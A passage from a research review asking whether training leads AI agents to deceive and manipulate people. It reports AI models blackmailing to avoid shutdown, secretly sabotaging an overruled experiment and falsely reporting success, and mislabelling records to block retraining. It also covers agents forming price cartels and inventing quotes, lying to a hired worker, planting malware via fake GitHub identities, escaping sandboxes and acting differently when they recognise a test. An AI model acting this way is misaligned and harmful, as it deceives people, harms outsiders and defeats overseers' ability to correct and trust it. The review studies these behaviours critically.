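| 30B, reasoning | 73.2% | 4.2% |

When the prompt encouraged instrumental strategies, the pretrained models already described them in most of their usable answers. Later training raised that rate somewhat, but it had a larger effect on how the models responded when told to avoid them. Pretraining evidently gives models the ability to write such plans, and a sentence in the prompt can affect the answers more than the difference between two versions of a model.

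The reported results omit tasks given without either instruction, so they don't show how the versions differ by default. They also exclude nonsensical answers, which only the pretrained models gave. Hoscilowicz cautions against interpreting differences of a few points, so the mixed results for the reasoning models don't support any conclusions.

### Insider trading and blackmail

Tests of conduct let a model act instead of only describing what it would do. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes an early one that Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, ran in 2023. A model managed an invented stock portfolio. Its manager emailed that the company needed better results, and another employee passed on an insider tip. When the manager later asked for a report, the model sometimes hid that it had used the tip. The researchers called this an existence proof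 and did not try to estimate how often it would happen in practice. One example from a finished model also cannot show which stage of training produced the behaviour.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested models from several companies in scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. In the blackmail scenario, a model with access to a fictional company's email faces being shut down. The emails show that an employee is having an affair, which the model can threaten to reveal. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* gives a blackmail rate of up to 96 percent for Claude Opus 4.

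The rate of blackmail depends heavily on the model and the setup. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used a version of the scenario with 11 emails and no goal in the default instructions. Qwen3-8B blackmailed someone in 1 of 400 attempts, while a specially trained version of the larger Qwen3.6-27B did so in 13 of 120.

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that such scenarios reveal little about how often models would behave this way elsewhere. They cite the blackmail study's supplementary material, which says that the scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put strong pressure on the model. In the guard example, this would be like removing the key and the honest request before measuring how often the agent lies.

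Summerfield and colleagues compare AI research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers relied on impressive anecdotes until the psychologist Herb Terrace systematically reviewed recordings of his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Summerfield and colleagues see similar problems in AI research, including selected examples, missing control conditions and language that assumes models have intentions. Palisade's chess study, for example, counted unexpected moves as hacks along with attempts to rewrite the board, and some of those moves may simply have been bad. The attempts to rewrite the board occurred in 74 percent of o3's games and 8 percent of DeepSeek R1's.

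A defender of staged tests could reply that one clear example is enough to reveal a dangerous ability. Summerfield and colleagues accept that examples can identify risks, but say only repeated measurement can distinguish a tendency from an accident. They also argue that a model that schemes only when told to is less worrying, because people can tell it to do something else.

Reinforcement strengthens a lie that earns reward even if the model lied only to follow instructions, so that distinction matters less for reinforcement. The criticism does more to weaken claims about the starting rate, because a scenario designed to make blackmail attractive cannot show how often a model would try it during ordinary training.

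### Where the blackmail came from

In *Teaching Claude Why*, an account of Anthropic's research, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated whether blackmail had been accidentally encouraged by safety training, had spread from other training, or came from pretraining. They conclude that it came largely from pretraining and that safety training had failed to correct it. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of chat conversations without tools. When the model acted as an agent, it could fall back on patterns from its pretraining data, which included science fiction about badly behaved AI systems.

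In a related sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the new name separated the model from the character it had learned to play in safety training. They also trained a pretrained model on invented stories about well-behaved AI systems before any chat training, and it misbehaved less. In a larger experiment that added documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent.

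These improvements are only indirect evidence about the cause, because better training could suppress blackmail wherever it came from. The researchers also followed models through reinforcement learning, which is more relevant here, and found that alignment continued to improve, even in a run without the new training data. No other test of conduct here comes as close to a comparison with an earlier checkpoint. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes a less favourable summary from the company, that its training after pretraining "wasn't making it worse" but was not making it better either. In both accounts, reinforcement did not cause the problem.

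However, Anthropic's reinforcement learning includes environments that reward harmless behaviour, so the result does not isolate the effect of rewarding success at a task. Sabotage did increase in the company's earlier experiment with environments chosen because they were easy to cheat in, so the effect of reinforcement can evidently depend on what it rewards.

### Scores of zero

According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. A score of zero can mean that a model has learned to avoid blackmail in general, or only in scenarios that resemble the test.

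Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing similar temptations, but its average rate of misbehaviour across three scenarios fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Training on conversations in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma worked equally well with far less data, although the model itself faced no temptation in them.

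Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. Later models' pretraining data could also have included descriptions of the blackmail scenario. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found mostly refusals in a small replication of the blackmail and espionage scenarios, and calls for harder, less well-known tests. Some of its blackmail runs reached their length limit before the model finished refusing.

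In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) wrote new scenarios. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment at a fictional AI laboratory, but the project leader decided to go ahead. The model replaced a file so that the experiment would have no effect, then reported success. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Of the 11 other models, only Kimi K2.6 intervened secretly, in one run.

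In another scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 played an assistant that had found evidence of a misleading safety claim. The company's leaders told it to drop the matter, and the software blocked its attempt to email outside auditors. The model then gave the evidence to Jenny, a junior researcher, pointed out that a human could post in a channel closed to AI assistants, and helped her word the post. It also told her it would not ask her to sacrifice her career. The model persuaded her by mostly truthful means. The scenario's instructions prevented the other characters from suggesting a leak. But another language model played Jenny, so her agreement does not show that a real employee would have done the same.

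The criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* still partly applies to these cases. Lynch and colleagues searched for interesting failures and adjusted the scenarios while testing particular models. They acknowledge this and advise against ranking models by the results. They report rates, but 11 out of 20 runs is compatible with a true rate from about 34 to 74 percent. They also don't compare the models with versions from before reinforcement learning.

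One of their experiments includes the kind of control that Summerfield and colleagues recommend. Another AI had refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds, and models had to label whether it had followed them. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74 percent of cases when told that the correct one would be used to train the refusals away, but in only 3 percent when the consequences were reversed. The records and the correct answers were the same, so the stated consequences must have caused the difference. This shows that a model may misreport to influence what happens next, but it doesn't show whether pretraining or later training taught it to.

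### Running a vending machine business

Vending-Bench, from the company Andon Labs, tests conduct over a longer period and gives models more choice. A model runs a simulated vending machine business for a simulated year (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*). It orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of which are adversarial. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location. The instructions were to do "whatever it takes" to maximize the bank balance (Manthorpe 2026, *Claude Opus 4.6*).

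Claude Opus 4.6 invented quotes from other suppliers to negotiate lower prices. Inc. reports that the model also organized a price cartel in the Arena, proposing $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. It directed competitors to expensive suppliers, and Futurism notes that it denied this several simulated months later.

Deception declined and then returned in later Claude models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes price cartels, lies about refunds and attempts to control a competitor's prices by Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Of these, Opus 4.8 engaged only in price-fixing, and did so less often. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that deceptive negotiation returned with Fable 5, which falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had offered a lower price. Fable 5 also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

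Claude Opus 5 also invented quotes. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it broke 11 truces with competitors, while a GPT model broke two and a Kimi model broke one. It paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs. It once recognized that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, a US competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements.

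These comparisons are between successive finished models, so they cannot show whether reinforcement learning caused the dishonesty or its temporary decline. The models were also told to do whatever it takes, which makes it hard to distinguish a tendency to deceive from a willingness to follow orders. Running the same simulation with an added instruction to negotiate honestly and obey the law would help to separate the two.

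It is also unclear how much the lying contributed to profits. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that Opus 5 won with a record $11,182, but that figure does not show what an equally capable honest player would have earned. Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 and earned less, but Andon Labs suspects that part of the drop came from long reasoning that filled the model's working memory, since Opus 4.8 did much better with a lower reasoning setting.

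Vending-Bench measures behaviour without training on it. If a developer used the final bank balance as a reward, the first false quote would appear early in training, since finished models already invent them.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may act differently if it recognizes that a scenario is a test. Suppose it blackmails someone in 10 percent of the runs where it doesn't recognize the test, and in none of the runs where it does. If training raises its recognition rate from 20 to 80 percent, the measured blackmail rate falls from 8 to 2 percent, even though the model is just as likely to blackmail someone when it thinks the situation is real. This could partly explain the decline in the OLMo study, because later checkpoints may have become better at noticing that a question was about safety.

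Recognising that a scenario is invented could also make a model more likely to misbehave. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude treated the blackmail prompt as the start of a dramatic story, in which an AI character might be expected to behave badly. A model that believes nobody can be harmed may also see less reason to hold back.

Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals associated with being tested raised its blackmail rate from 0 to about 7 percent. This suggests that the original rate of zero depended partly on the model recognizing the test, though changing a network's internal activity can have other effects. In 12 of 20 runs of the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in an evaluation. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to support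 a conclusion.

Telling a model that a scenario is real does not solve the problem. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* told the specially trained Qwen3.6-27B that the mailbox was a live corporate account. The model resorted to blackmail in 8, 13 or 20 of 120 runs, depending on where the statement appeared in the prompt, compared with 13 of 120 without it. The model may not have believed the statement, or its belief may not have affected its behaviour.

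Researchers also cannot rely on a model to mention its suspicions. For their main examples, Lynch and colleagues chose cases in which the model did not say it was being tested, but they acknowledge that it could have recognized the test without saying so. Other studies ask models to identify tests from transcripts. Summerfield and colleagues caution that a model that can tell tests from real use in other conversations may not recognize when it is being tested itself.

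Manthorpe reports that Opus 4.6 worked out that it was in a simulation during Vending-Bench, and according to Retail Systems, the models in the later Arena test also knew they were in one. If the models treated the suppliers as parts of a game, the models' lies, like those told in *Among Us*, are weaker evidence about how they would treat a real supplier.

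## Incidents in which agents reached real people and systems

The suppliers in Vending-Bench were programs, but in a few well-documented cases agents have dealt with real people and companies. These case reports can show that something happens but not how often, because people don't usually report uneventful runs. They also rarely show why it happened. Most come from organizations describing their own tests or products.

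### A hired worker and a CAPTCHA

In March 2023, OpenAI outlined a test in which GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out programs. The worker came from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs. Vice noted at the time that some details of the experiment were unclear. *The TaskRabbit example*, by ARC Evals (the testing group that later became METR), supplied those details and showed that the testers had helped GPT-4 a great deal.

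The prompt told the model that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. It also supplied a TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card with $250. The model had no browser, so a researcher carried out its commands by hand and typed back what the screen showed.

The model offered $20 for the job, and a worker opened the account. When the login page showed another CAPTCHA, the model planned to give it to a copy of itself. The researcher replaced this plan with a sentence saying that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model then asked the worker, who solved one. The site showed another, and the worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. The model reasoned that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse, and told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The worker sent the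 answer, but the CAPTCHA had already expired, and the researcher ended the test.

The model came up with the excuse itself, although the false name in the prompt already had it posing as a person. The case shows that a model will sometimes try deception without being told to lie. The testers made the deception possible by providing the account and the money and carrying out the model's actions, and no reward depended on the result. It is unclear whether the lie worked, since the worker had already solved one CAPTCHA without any excuse and might have solved the next one anyway.

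### Invented identities on GitHub

Three years later, an agent lied to strangers with much less help. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models in 122 runs to compare two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions, all aimed at the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

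One Mythos 5 agent took the most serious actions. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the agent mistakenly thought it could get into the simulated network by infecting an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agent researched the people behind the project, opened accounts under invented names and proposed a code change with malware hidden in it.

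A student in Texas publicly warned the project's maintainer that the change was malicious. The agent altered the code, said it had left the harmful part in by accident, and kept pressing the maintainer to accept the change. It also used a second account to pose as an independent user who had reviewed the code and found it useful. The student told Reuters that he began to doubt his conclusion after reading the two accounts' replies. He then ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed it was malicious, and the maintainer rejected the change.

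The same agent emailed malicious files to developers and planted hidden instructions for AI coding assistants. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but it says only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome in several cases.

In a separate run, an agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts. An agent that finds a ready-made account and instructions is more likely to take unsanctioned actions than one that starts from nothing, so the runs were not independent and are a poor basis for estimating a rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21 percent. If the runs had been independent, the true rate for that setup would probably lie between 11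 and 35 percent.

### How the test made this possible

The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would, and it stresses that they did not escape from a sandbox. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous activity. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the internet or to avoid deceiving people, because the institute had not thought that models with safety training needed such instructions.

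Some of the prompts were also wrong and led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within its permitted scope, which made going outside that scope more attractive. The faulty prompts cannot fully explain the behavior, because in other runs agents went outside the scope even though they had the information needed to solve the challenge as intended.

UK AISI writes that the agent was "never instructed to deceive" and that deception emerged from its pursuit of the task. That is accurate, but the task was to break into a network, and human attackers commonly use false identities to do so. The agent used a familiar method of attack on people who had not agreed to take part. The incident is weaker evidence of what a model would do when asked to arrange a meeting or fix a bug.

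Two of the four conditions for reinforcement clearly held. The strategy was possible, because the institute had left the internet open, and the agent tried it. It worked only briefly, when the student wavered. Even if the maintainer had accepted, it would not have helped the agent, because the project had nothing to do with the simulated network. A verifier that checked for the protected data would not have rewarded the effort, so training on this exact challenge would not have favoured the strategy.

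### Who the agent thought it was deceiving

Carroll and colleagues' definition requires an intent to deceive, which an agent might not have if it takes its target for a character in an exercise, even though its messages mislead a real person. In August, the institute described the evidence on this point as mixed. At one stage the agent reasoned that GitHub was "genuinely real", according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, but it still treated the developers as part of the exercise.

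Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by replaying the incident with simulated tools. On long tasks, a program periodically replaces the agent's history with a summary. The researchers paused the replay just before the agent submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 statements to the summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

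With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Five other models also frequently kept attacking in situations where they had said, when asked, that this would harm someone. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. The size of the gap between what models said and what they did depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

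The agent's mistake therefore involved more than a lack of information. Järviniemi and colleagues call it motivated reasoning because the model's errors all favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They found 15 kinds of invalid argument for that conclusion and no clearly invalid argument that he was real. For example, Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such files.

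These replays begin in the middle of an attack, and a model may just continue it. The researchers therefore also built 100 new simulated scenarios in which the agent had a permitted target and a record of failed attempts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent. The rate was 8 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1 percent or less for the other four models. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 54 of its 200 runs and went on to influence a simulated human reviewer in 11 of them.

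Like other staged tests, the scenarios have the weakness that models can suspect they are being tested. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of its runs that its tools were returning invented results. The newer Claude models rarely attacked, but they were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect a test of their alignment. Several of the models that held back mainly reasoned that an attack was out of scope or harmful. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped, they mostly cited practical obstacles, which a more capable model might overcome.

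Anthropic's separate analysis also found Mythos 5 unusual. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83 percent of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. The institute announced in August that it planned an independent review by METR, but in October it was still sharing the transcripts with METR. The detailed findings therefore came from the organization that ran the test and the company that made the model.

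### Break-ins that worked through software

Two other disclosures that summer involved larger breaches but less contact with people. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reproduces a notice that describes unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Unlike the agents in the institute's test, these agents had exploited weaknesses in their sandbox to get out.

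Greenblatt, Cotra and Wijk investigated the attack for METR and Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. Gathering such information is an instrumental strategy, and it led the agents into another company's systems, which they entered by exploiting software rather than by persuading an employee to let them in.

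On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during evaluations built by an outside partner. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it available. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts this with the institute's test, where the access was deliberate.

Anthropic published a fuller analysis in September. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with a similar name, downloaded the company's user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped after identifying them as real. It continued in most replays, so it may have stopped only by chance. Anthropic also reported a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

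In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site where programmers download code. Publishing required an account, the account required an email address, and most email providers required a phone number, so the agent looked for money to pay for a number. It eventually found an email provider that did not require one. These steps were instrumental, much like fetching a key to open a door. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that scan new packages automatically. One of the systems leaked its credentials, which the agent used to enter that company's live database.

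The package depended on other people treating it as ordinary software, so the distinction between working through software and working through people is not exact. But this agent, unlike the agent on GitHub, did not have to answer anyone's doubts. The agents in these cases attempted break-ins, some of which worked, but the cases provide little evidence about persuasion.

Anthropic first said the breaches happened because its models believed the targets were simulated. In September, it withdrew that explanation as too strong. When researchers showed Mythos 5 the results of its commands one at a time, without the history of the attack, it classified 79 percent as coming from real systems. During the incident, it had clearly recognized only about 1 percent as signs of the real internet. It also admitted that its actions might cause harm 27 percent of the time when told that its operators would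 not read the answer, compared with 13 percent otherwise.

A reminder of which systems were in scope made Mythos 5 stop in 90 percent of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier. An instruction can thus have much less effect after a few more steps by the agent. This matters more for a long attempt to persuade someone than for a single false email.

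After these incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. That is reassuring, but the scan doesn't give a useful incident rate, because an agent without outside access can't cause such an incident, and only 9.2 million transcripts showed enough sign of internet access to need a closer look.

### A public attack on a maintainer

All of these agents were taking part in tests, but in February 2026 an agent in ordinary use proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the project's volunteer maintainers, rejected the change because the task was meant for human contributors. The agent responded by looking into his past work and publishing a blog post that accused him by name of prejudice and speculated about his motives. It later published an apology.

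The agent's anonymous operator came forward afterwards. The operator described the project as a social experiment with little supervision, and said nobody told the agent to write the post or checked it before publication. But the agent was instructed to have a combative personality and not to back down. The operator is the only source for much of this, so it is uncertain how far the attack was the agent's own idea.

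If the post was meant to get the code accepted, it was an attempt at coercion in Carroll and colleagues' terms, since Shambaugh could see the pressure and did not assent to it. The agent may equally have been acting out the personality it had been given, with no further purpose. The case shows that an agent can publish such an attack, but the post did not change Shambaugh's decision, and there is no sign that anything rewarded the agent for trying.

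### Whether training was responsible

None of these incidents shows that reinforcement strengthened a strategy involving people, since a single use of a strategy does not show how the model acquired it. ROME's mining and the breakout by OpenAI's search agent happened during training, but neither relied on persuading a person.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest one way that training could have contributed. If a model can finish its task and earn reward by concluding that a target is simulated, training may favour models that reach that conclusion whether or not it is true. The model would only have to learn to dismiss reasons for stopping, not to deceive anyone in particular, and pretraining would supply the false identities. They describe their evidence as indirect because they had no access to the details of Anthropic's training.

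Anthropic did have access, and its findings give the idea only limited support. It found examples of biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but they did not become more frequent during training. It could not identify a single cause. Adding more environments that reward good conduct reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, so the conduct rewarded in training does seem to affect such reasoning.

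The flat trend is evidence against the simple account that ordinary rewards steadily strengthened this kind of reasoning. The reasoning could still have increased in some environments while decreasing in others. The trend also describes how the model reasoned about evidence, not how often it deceived people, and it depends on Anthropic's own automatic classifiers. METR has agreed to investigate the company's incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff.

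Comparing Mythos 5's checkpoints, as Alparslan and colleagues did with OLMo's, would test the role of training more directly, but the published replays use only finished models.

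## Experiments on whether models can carry out social strategies

An agent also needs several abilities to reach a goal by using people. In the database example, it has to know that an invented approval can get someone access, predict how this administrator would react, decide to write the email without being prompted, and keep its story consistent if the administrator asks questions. Tests that ask a model to write down its plans measure only whether it knows that such tactics can work. The agent that pressed a GitHub maintainer to accept malicious code chose its tactic unprompted and showed some ability to keep its story consistent. Researchers have also studied these abilities separately in the laboratory, and their results seem to conflict. Models have failed simple tests of predicting what people will do, yet they have changed people's minds more effectively than champion debaters.

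### Knowing what someone believes

Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs and wishes to others *theory of mind*. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests it in language models with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of crisps is mouldy inside, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three two-choice questions about each story. For this story, the questions are whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and whether paying was reasonable, given that she paid. A later version of the paper adds newer models, including GPT-5.

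| Model | What the person knows | What the person will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Guessing would score 50 percent, so a score of 15 percent means that GPT-4o repeatedly made the same mistake. It judged people as if they knew facts given only to the reader. In another story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and her neighbour sees only the toolbox. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, even when it was told to reason step by step.

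A model that makes this mistake, and so expects people to act on the truth, would underestimate how often a lie like an invented approval succeeds, and might not try it. Such a lie works because the administrator cannot tell that the approval is invented.

The models often had the knowledge they needed. Gu and colleagues gave each model a prompt that included its own earlier answer about what the person knew. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score then rose from 67 to 97 percent on behaviour and from 25 to 84 percent on judgement. GPT-4o also improved, but got only 42 percent of the judgements right.

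Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, asked whether three small open models fail in this way because they lack the ability or because they do not use it. Llama-3.1-8B correctly identified what the person believed in 99 percent of the stories but predicted the person's behaviour in only 29 percent. A reminder raised the behaviour score to 63 percent, and briefly retraining the model on a related question and its answer raised it to 70. Much of the ability could therefore be elicited, but it did not transfer well. When the related question and answer were shown in the prompt, the model's score on behaviour rose to 66 percent, but its score on judgement fell from 26 to 14.

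These scores also depend on how researchers run the test. For the same Llama model, Gu and colleagues reported 88, 39 and 55 percent on the three questions, while Saxena and colleagues reported 99, 29 and 26 percent. Neither study includes a model released in 2026, so they do not show that the strongest current models still have the gap.

### Knowing a better move and not making it

A similar gap can appear between what models say when asked and what they do. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tested models on six games, including NetHack, a dungeon game that takes people years to master. GPT-4o often died in NetHack from eating rotten food, although it correctly called rotten food very dangerous when asked. The best model, o1-preview, got through an average of 1.5 percent of the game. These results come from 2024 models choosing one action at a time without special prompting,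 so they are weak evidence of what a 2026 agent could do.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured the gap more precisely by giving Gemma 2 models a *bandit problem*, in which a player repeatedly chooses among buttons with unknown average payouts. A good player has to try unfamiliar buttons before settling on one. A standard algorithm scores each button by its average payout so far plus a bonus, which is larger for buttons it has pressed less often, and then presses the button with the highest score.

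The researchers asked the 27-billion-parameter model to write out this algorithm, do the calculation and act on the result. Its calculation identified the right button 87 percent of the time. But after a correct calculation, it pressed that button only 21 percent of the time, and 58 percent of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

Reinforcement learning then narrowed the gap between the reward the two smaller models earned, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and the reward from the best possible play. After 30,000 updates, the smallest model tried 12 percentage points more of the available buttons. Adding a bonus of 1 point during training for each new button it tried raised that share further, from about 50 to 70 percent. In noughts and crosses, its average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 would mean winning every game.

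The researchers compared the same models before and after training, so this is direct evidence that reinforcement can improve how a model acts. It is less direct evidence about the gap, which they measured in the 27-billion-parameter model and not in the ones they trained. The experiment also didn't involve another person's beliefs. The result matters for social strategies mainly because of exploration. A model that sticks with the first approach that works will rarely try writing to an administrator, so reinforcement has little to strengthen. A bonus for untried actions would make the model try more strategies, including ones the designer doesn't want it to find.

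### A listener whose beliefs are hidden

Predicting Mary's behaviour takes one step, while persuading someone may require finding out what they think and then planning what to tell them. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, test this kind of planning with a game called MindGames. A persuader tries to get a listener to choose one of three policy proposals, each with three effects. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the listener doesn't know four of them.

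Suppose the listener wants slower AI development and more public trust. It currently favours proposal C, while the persuader wants A. The listener will switch to A if the persuader tells it that A slows development and C speeds it up. But if the persuader adds that B slows development and increases trust, the listener will choose B. The rules forbid false statements, so the persuader has to win by revealing the first two facts and withholding the two about B.

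The listener is a program that always picks the proposal it values most, given the facts it has. It answers questions honestly but gives no information unasked. In one version of the game, the persuader can see the listener's information and preferences. In the other, the persuader has to ask about them.

A persuader who reveals facts at random rarely wins. If it makes *n* disclosures, possibly repeating itself, its chance is

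$$P(\text{win})=\left(\tfrac{7}{9}\right)^n\left[1-2\left(\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^n+\left(\tfrac{5}{7}\right)^n\right].$$

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts. The bracket is the chance that both useful facts come up when all the disclosures are drawn from the other seven facts. The persuader probably misses a useful fact if it makes few disclosures and probably reveals a harmful one if it makes many. Its chance of success is highest with six disclosures, at 7.5 percent.

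Moore and colleagues recruited 124 people to play as persuaders. They won 29 percent of games when the listener's thoughts were hidden and 22 percent when they were visible, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78 percent of the visible games but did no better than chance in the hidden ones. It could work out what to say when shown the listener's thoughts, but it did not reliably find them out when they were hidden.

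A second paper from the group, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), repeated the test with o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, and then replaced the program with people, who played a role with assigned values in one experiment and kept their own values in another.

| Listener | Listener's mind | Human persuaders | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
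| Program | Hidden | 29% | 6% |
| Program | Visible | 22% | 65% |
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 34% | 51% |
| Person with assigned values | Visible | 35% | 66% |
| Person with own values | Hidden | 37% | 43% |
| Person with own values | Visible | 54% | 94% |

When the program's mental state was hidden, o3 made more than twice as many disclosures as people did and asked fewer questions. It won 6 percent of these games, about what random disclosures would achieve. The same approach worked on human listeners playing assigned roles. With them, o3 won half of the hidden games while asking an average of 0.4 questions per game.

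The comparisons with human listeners are small. The 94 percent comes from 18 games, and o3's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant only when the persuader could see the listener's mental state. The researchers also excluded about half of the completed games with human listeners, because the listener's initial choice did not match their assigned or stated values. Even so, o3 clearly did far better with people than with the program.

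People were easier to persuade than the program, partly because they volunteered what they wanted to know. There must be other reasons too, because the program would have been persuaded in only 2 percent of o3's hidden games with role-playing listeners if it had received the same facts. Courtesy may explain some of the remaining difference. When two proposals were equally good for the listener, the program kept its original choice, whereas a person could go along with the persuader without losing anything. Moore and colleagues also found that o3 sometimes argued that listeners should value different things, which could not have affected the program.

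They interpret the results as evidence that o3 relies on associations between arguments and reactions, without a model of how beliefs cause behaviour. But they acknowledge other possible reasons for its failure in the hidden games, including poor multi-step planning and difficulty with a conversation partner that is less helpful than a person. These papers include no results for a newer model, so the 6 percent figure applies to only one 2025 model.

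### Debate champions and canvassers

Results of ordinary persuasion trials vary widely, with some finding that models persuade at least as well as people and others that they do worse. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the variation to context. Two of the trials more favourable to models were by Salvi and colleagues (2025), who tested GPT-4 in conversation, and Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), who paid human persuaders for success in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. However, online workers are not necessarily good at persuasion, even with an incentive.

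Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues therefore recruited stronger opponents for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or a model, and rated the proposal again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both from 2026.

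The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the models moved it. Both are in points on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | The models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
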